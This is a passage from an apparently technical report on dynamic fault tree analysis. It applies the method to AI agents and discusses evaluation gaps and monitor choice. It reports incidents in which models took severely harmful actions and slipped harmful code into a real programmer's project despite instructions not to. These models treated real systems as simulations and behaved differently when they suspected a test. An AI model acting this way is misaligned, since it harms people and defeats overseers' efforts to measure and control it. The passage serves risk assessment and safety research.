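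The researchers divided the car's speed and position into cells, which gave 2,250 combinations with the three brake conditions. They moved time forward in steps of two-thirds of a second. The program then searched backward from the collision for the cells that led to it, and dropped paths with a probability below 10⁻⁸. Any brake fault in the last moments caused a collision. After the researchers made the car start braking at 30 metres instead of 20, the program found no path to a collision above the cutoff.

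Hejase and colleagues' finding about braking distance is sound, but they miscalculate the fault probabilities. They give each fault a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour and then use the same number as its probability in a single step. The probability of a fault in a step of two-thirds of a second should be about 4 × 10⁻¹¹. This is below the cutoff, so the original design would have passed as well. An empty tree is therefore evidence of safety only if the inputs and the cutoff are right.

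A backward search of this kind would be very hard to run on an agent. The car simulator can start from any cell, because six numbers and the state of the brakes describe the car completely. To start an agent in an arbitrary state, someone would have to write a plausible context of many thousands of words.

Test environments for agents can also have faults that are hard to notice. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) reports four silent faults in its own test database. For example, a search with unfamiliar syntax returned an empty list instead of an error, so it looked to the agent as though nobody matched. A misspelled field name returned the entire database as though the filter had worked. The researchers threw out 51 runs, and they found the most damaging fault only by deliberately looking for ways the environment might be protecting the agent. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations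 Across Domains* (2026), an imitation of GitHub did not accept a common search command that agents kept trying.

Using language models to simulate users is another problem, because many branches depend on what the user replies. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 customer-service tasks and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. The models were too cooperative. They gave all the information at the start and rarely objected when the agent made a mistake, which raised the agent's success rate. The best model scored 76 out of 100 on an index of similarity to real users, while different groups of people scored 93 when compared with each other.

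The effect on outcomes was smaller than the effect on behaviour. After sorting the tasks by difficulty, Zhou and colleagues found that the agent's success rate with the better simulators differed from its rate with people by about 10 percentage points, compared with 8 points between groups of people. That difference may be tolerable when measuring ordinary success rates, but it is less so for a tree of failures, because a run can recover when a user objects to a mistake. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found a large gap between real users and 24 simulators in coding and writing tasks.

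### Test rates compared with rates in real use

The best direct evidence on how well misbehaviour rates in tests predict those in real use comes from OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut them off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next reply. They measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred in these replies and compared the rates with those in real conversations after the newer model's release.

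The predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, while the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test environment and the real one, such as tools that behaved differently. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. When a rate changed by at least half between models, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 84 per cent of the time. But over all 20 categories, it was no more accurate than assuming that the new model would behave like the old one.

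These were single replies, whereas a tree multiplies many probabilities together. If a test environment doubled the probability of passing each of the six levels, the final estimate would be 64 times the true value. Splitting can reduce the sampling error to 23 per cent, but no number of extra runs would reveal this bias. The errors may partly cancel if the probabilities are too high at some levels and too low at others, but not when one cause affects all the levels.

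### Agents that take their surroundings for a simulation

One such cause is the agent's own view of whether its surroundings are real. In the incidents that Anthropic investigated, the models were told they had no internet access, but they did. Mythos 5 kept calling the real internet a simulation. When the researchers later showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, the copies judged 79 per cent of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated 1 per cent of them that way. The research model did better, recognising 31 per cent while it was examining the question, compared with 66 per cent for its separate copies.

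Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, the newer Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent and Opus 5 in 31 per cent. In every harmful run, the model had described the systems or the people as fake, which they were in this simulation. The rates are also probably high because the program that ran the tests was trying to provoke misbehaviour.

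An agent's awareness that it is being tested can lower or raise a measured rate. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5 had tried during a test to slip harmful code into a real programmer's project. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the run from edited summaries, with a program imitating the outside world. Even after 16 edits indicating that the programmer was a real person with no part in the test, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When the summary included an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

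The newer Opus 5.5 never attacked, but its reasoning showed more awareness that it might be in an alignment test, which generally led models to hold back. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this analysis because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the result.

The consequence for a tree is easiest to see in a formula. Let s be the share of runs in which the agent treats its surroundings as simulated, h₁ the probability of harm in those runs, and h₂ the probability in the others:

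P(harm) = s · h₁ + (1 − s) · h₂

Mythos 5.1 did severe harm in 33 per cent of the simulated runs. In every one of those runs it called something in the simulation fake, so we can take h₂ as zero. If s was 0.6 in the test (an invented figure), then h₁ is 0.55. The probability of harm in real use would still be 33 per cent if s stayed at 0.6, but about 3 per cent if s fell to 0.05. A test cannot measure s in real use, and the incidents show that s can be high on the real internet, at least when the instructions are misleading.

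This correction also assumes that the agent's view of its surroundings affects what it does. It clearly did for the research model, because inserting one sentence raised the share of runs that stopped from none to all. For Mythos 5 the evidence is much weaker. When Anthropic made the surroundings look more real just before the model committed to its plan, the share of reruns in which the model wrote in its reasoning that the target might be real rose from 11 to 88 per cent. About 45 per cent of reruns went beyond the test environment with or without this change. Only a plain statement that the system was on the public internet ended the original attack, and even then 22 per cent of the reruns looked for a simulated way to carry it out. For a model like this, a lower s in real use would not mean a lower risk, so an analyst who applied the formula would underestimate the risk.

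Starting from real records avoids part of the problem. Williams and colleagues found that models continuing real conversations suspected a test about as rarely as in real use, and much less often than in ordinary safety tests. An analyst could save states from an agent's real work, continue from them in an isolated copy of its environment, and compare each branch's predicted frequency with its frequency in later real runs.

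A one-in-a-million harm is too rare to check against real runs, but the early levels of a splitting tree are common enough. If the probability of reaching each level from the one before is 0.1, then 10,000 real runs should include about 1,000 that reach the first level, 100 that reach the second and 10 that reach the third. If the tree's estimates for those three levels are wrong, there is no reason to trust its estimate for the sixth, which is the one-in-a-million harm.

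## How much order and timing change the answer, and at what cost

Saving, restarting and rerunning an agent takes far more work than drawing a static fault tree. In the worked examples, the static result ranges from less than half the dynamic result to about ten thousand times the dynamic result, which gives an idea of how much accuracy the extra work can add.

The table compares failure probabilities, using the simplest static model of each system.

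| Case, and what depends on time | Static result | Dynamic result | Error of the static result | Data for the dynamic model | How to check the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup power, 100 hours: the switch must fail before the mains | 0.0173 | 0.0132 | A third too high | Failure rates | By hand |
| Cold spare, 100 hours: the spare cannot fail while idle | 0.0091 | 0.0047 | About 2 times too high | Failure rates in use and idle | By hand |
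| Lost file, ten-hour run: the check restarts after a crash | 0.0060 | 0.000035 | 170 times too high | Crash, restart and error rates | Against logs |
| Emergency power supply, 10,000 hours: technicians repair one source before the next fails | 0.41 | 0.000038 | About 10,000 times too high | Failure and repair rates for 81 events | By reading the likeliest sequences |
| Two-part mission: a part lost in phase 1 stays lost | 0.20 | 0.34 | 40 per cent too low | Chance of losing a part in each phase | By inspecting parts between phases |
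| Heated tank with a stuck valve: pumps fail sooner as the liquid warms | 0.33 | 0.75 | Less than half the dynamic result | Failure rates at each temperature, equations for the tank | Against a test tank |
| Harm after 10 minutes on average, detection after 5 | None | 0 to 0.39 | No result | Distributions of both times | Against timed incidents, including errors that nobody caught |

These figures come from small worked examples and a few published models. None comes from a whole plant that engineers analysed both ways, so the errors in a full plant assessment could be larger or smaller.

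### Too high, too low or missing

The static result is too high where a combination of failures does harm in only some orders. If n failures are all rare and have constant rates, every order is about equally likely. If only one order does harm, as with the priority-AND gate, the static result is about n! times too high. The error is smaller if several orders do harm. For example, if three failures do harm only when a particular one comes last, two of the six orders are harmful, and the static result is about three times too high.

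The same rule applies to cold spares. The error from leaving recovery out of a model has no such limit, and it grows as repairs get faster.

The static result is too low when an early failure makes later trouble more likely but the analyst gives each event a fixed probability. In the two-part mission, the error comes from calculating the phases separately instead of in one static tree. In the tank, it comes from using the same failure rates for hot and cool pumps. So an analyst can't assume that leaving out time gives a conservative estimate.

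A static tree can include an event called "detection comes too late", but it can't calculate the probability that harm comes before detection. Knowing the average time to each is not enough to calculate it either, as the wide range in the last row shows.

### One power supply in six models

Schilling (2015), in *Contribution to Temporal Fault Tree Analysis without Modularization*, applied several methods to the same small system and data, so differences in the results come from the methods. A source supplies power through a switch and path A. If path A fails, the switch moves the supply to path B. Over 400 hours, the switch fails with probability 0.002, each path with probability 0.0004 and the source with probability 0.0000004. A switch failure matters only if it happens before path A fails.

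| Model | Failure probability | Compared with the Markov chain |
|---|---|---|
| Markov chain | 9.594 × 10⁻⁷ | – |
| Static tree, failure if the switch and path A both fail | 1.36 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.4 times too high |
| Static tree, failure if the switch fails at all | 0.0020 | About 2,100 times too high |
| Dynamic tree, path A both inside and outside the dynamic part | 8.79 × 10⁻⁷ | 8 per cent too low |
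| Dynamic tree, path A entered as two separate events | 9.596 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 per cent too high |
| Schilling's own method, which adds order to the logic of the tree | 9.594 × 10⁻⁷ | The same |

The two static trees differ from each other far more than the better one differs from the Markov chain. Choosing a sensible static approximation therefore matters more here than choosing between static and dynamic models. In the worse static tree, the switch's failure alone also stops the supply, so engineers might buy a second switch that the system doesn't need. Schilling gives such unnecessary expense as a reason to avoid crude approximations.

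The dynamic tree's result is 8 per cent too low for a less obvious reason. The program applied the condition "switch first, then path A" wherever path A appeared, including in its combination with path B, where order does not matter. An 8 per cent error is harmless, but this one underestimates the risk, whereas both static trees overestimate it.

### When a dynamic model changes the decision

The best argument for a dynamic model is that it can reverse a decision. Schilling gives an apparent example, a car's electronic control system with 34 basic events and a safety limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. His method gives 6.1 × 10⁻⁹ after 1,000 hours. He writes that replacing the priority-AND gates with ordinary AND gates would nearly double this figure, putting it over the limit.

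That conclusion depends on counting one pair of failures twice. The system fails if both its sensors fail, in either order. Schilling's method lists the two orders separately, but a static tree has only one combination for the pair. Counting it once gives a static result of 8.1 × 10⁻⁹, which is a third higher than the dynamic one and still within the limit. Since the result grows roughly with the square of the failure rates, the static result would exceed the limit while the dynamic one stayed within it only if the true rates were about 11 to 28 per cent higher than assumed. Schilling gave every event the same rate, one failure per million hours, so the inputs are far too imprecise for that difference to matter.

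The BMW study is stronger evidence. Ghadhab and colleagues compared two versions of the design in which a safety path takes over from the nominal path. One runs the safety path on two driving computers. The other runs it on a single computer with extra checks, which catch 99.9 per cent of faults but load the hardware so heavily that faults become ten times as frequent.

| Measure | Safety path on two computers | Safety path on one computer with extra checks |
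|---|---|---|
| Probability of failure within 10,000 hours | 0.010 | 0.012 |
| Probability of failure or degraded mode within 10,000 hours | 0.052 | 0.052 |
| Average time from degraded mode to failure | 230,000 hours | 21,000 hours |
| Probability of becoming degraded and then failing within an hour | 4.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ |

The versions are almost the same in the first two rows, but once degraded, the car with a single computer for its safety path fails about eleven times sooner on average. Someone deciding how long a degraded car may stay on the road needs that figure, and Ghadhab and colleagues note that static trees can't provide most such measures. But if every degraded car stopped within an hour, the difference would hardly matter, because both probabilities in the last row are tiny compared with the total risk.

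### A factor of two against a factor of ten

The best argument against a dynamic model is that the uncertainty in its inputs is often larger than the correction it makes. In the lost-file example, accounting for order halves the one-hour result from 0.0001 to 0.00005. Suppose the probability of a wrong command, 0.02, could be up to ten times higher or lower. The static result then ranges from 0.00001 to 0.001 and the corrected one from 0.000005 to 0.0005, so the two ranges mostly overlap.

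The same point holds if the analyst is unsure about the effect of timing itself. If two independent factors multiply, one uncertain by a factor of ten either way and the other by a factor of two, and both have lognormal distributions, their combined uncertainty is:

combined factor = exp √[(ln 10)² + (ln 2)²] = 11.1

Removing all uncertainty about timing would reduce this from 11.1 to 10, while measuring the agent's error rate to within a factor of three would reduce it to 3.7. An analyst with time for only one should measure the error rate.

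The conclusion changes when the question is which of two safeguards to use. Suppose a company can afford only one monitor for its agent. The accurate monitor recognises 99 per cent of errors and takes 8 minutes on average to stop the agent. The fast monitor recognises 90 per cent and takes 2 minutes. If c is the share of errors that a monitor recognises, m is its average time to stop the agent, with an exponential distribution, and the harm comes exactly T minutes after the error, then:

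P(harm, given an error) = 1 − c · (1 − e^(−T/m))

| Time to harm | Accurate monitor | Fast monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in a static tree | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 5 minutes | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| 10 minutes | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| 19 minutes | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 60 minutes | 0.011 | 0.10 |

If the harm takes 10 minutes, the fast monitor is almost three times better than the accurate one, but a static tree that includes only missed errors makes the accurate monitor look ten times better.

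The agent's error rate doesn't affect this choice, even if it is uncertain by a factor of ten, because it multiplies the risk with either monitor by the same amount. Similarly, Jackson and colleagues argue that two AI risk models can give very different estimates of damage and still rank interventions in the same order, which may matter more for a decision than the absolute figures.

Here the company mainly needs to know whether the harm takes more or less than 19 minutes. If it could take anything from 5 minutes to an hour, the dynamic model can't settle the choice either, but it does show that the company should measure how long the harm takes. Without the model, the company might have focused on the error rate, which doesn't affect the choice.

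### What a dynamic model costs

Static trees are much easier to compute. Basgöze and colleagues tested 215 of them, the largest with 1,567 basic events, and Storm calculated the failure probability of most within a second. The largest dynamic tree in the BMW study had 114 basic events and took more than half an hour. Basic events in a static tree can also have any distribution of failure times, whereas solving a dynamic tree as a Markov chain requires constant rates. An analyst with good data on how parts wear out may therefore have to discard some of it to model the order of failures.

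Reviewers may also find the results hard to check. Ghadhab and colleagues write that Markov chains for systems like theirs are usually too large to understand, although the dynamic trees that produce them stay fairly small. In Schilling's comparison, the commercial program listed the dangerous combinations without their order, so a reviewer who saw "switch and path A" could not tell whether the program had the order right. Programs that list whole sequences, such as Figseq, avoid this problem.

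A badly chosen dynamic gate can also give a less accurate answer than a static gate. For the agent that makes two errors an hour, the true probability was 0.63, but the priority-AND gate gave 0.05, while an ordinary AND gate gives 0.65. Reviewers of such a model have to understand the rules of its gates as well as the system.

### Cheaper middle courses

An analyst can often avoid a full dynamic model by calculating the failure probability for the best and worst orders of failure. For Schilling's power supply, the worst case is that the switch always fails before path A, which gives 1.36 × 10⁻⁶. The best case is that it never does, so only the source and the two paths matter, which gives 5.6 × 10⁻⁷. If the limit is 10⁻⁵, the system passes in both cases and doesn't need a dynamic model. If the limit is 10⁻⁶, whether the system passes depends on the order.

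The next step is to count the harmful orders. If the failures are rare, have constant rates and stay unrepaired, the analyst can multiply each combination's static probability by its share of harmful orders. For the power supply, this takes one line:

0.0004 × 0.0004 + ½ × 0.002 × 0.0004 + 0.0000004 = 9.6 × 10⁻⁷

The result is within 0.1 per cent of the Markov chain's. Schilling recommends starting with rough, cautious figures in this way and refining them only if the result exceeds the limit, beginning with the largest contributors. Bouissou likewise asks participants in his benchmark to find a simplified model that accounts for 80 per cent of the risk.

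The best and worst failure orders give valid bounds only if an extra failure can never help. In the heated tank, an extra failure sometimes did help, so the worst case is harder to identify.

If timing matters in only one part of a system, modularization lets the analyst keep the rest of the fault tree static. Basgöze and colleagues found that modularization works best when the dynamic parts are near the bottom of the tree, where they often represent single components. Event trees allow a similar mix of static and dynamic parts. According to *Simulation-based Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2022), analysts use dynamic event trees more than other dynamic methods because the trees fit directly into existing risk models. The same paper describes a 2013 patent by Dugan and colleagues that uses dynamic fault trees at the branching points of such a model.

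If the dynamic part shares an event with the rest of the tree, one workaround is to enter that event twice, as Schilling did with path A. This is safe when the two copies are in alternative routes to failure, joined by an OR gate. It can be dangerous under an AND gate, because the calculation then requires two independent failures where one would be enough.

When recovery matters most, a three-state chain may be enough, as it was for the lost file. In that example, the analyst needs only the rates of crashes, restarts and wrong commands, and the probability that the backup is missing.

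A small chain also makes it easy to see which input needs more work. Jackson and colleagues suggest changing the inputs one at a time, because an inaccurate input matters less if changing it hardly affects the result. In the three-state model of an agent's errors, survival depends heavily on the chance of recovery, so researchers should measure that chance before adding a fourth state.
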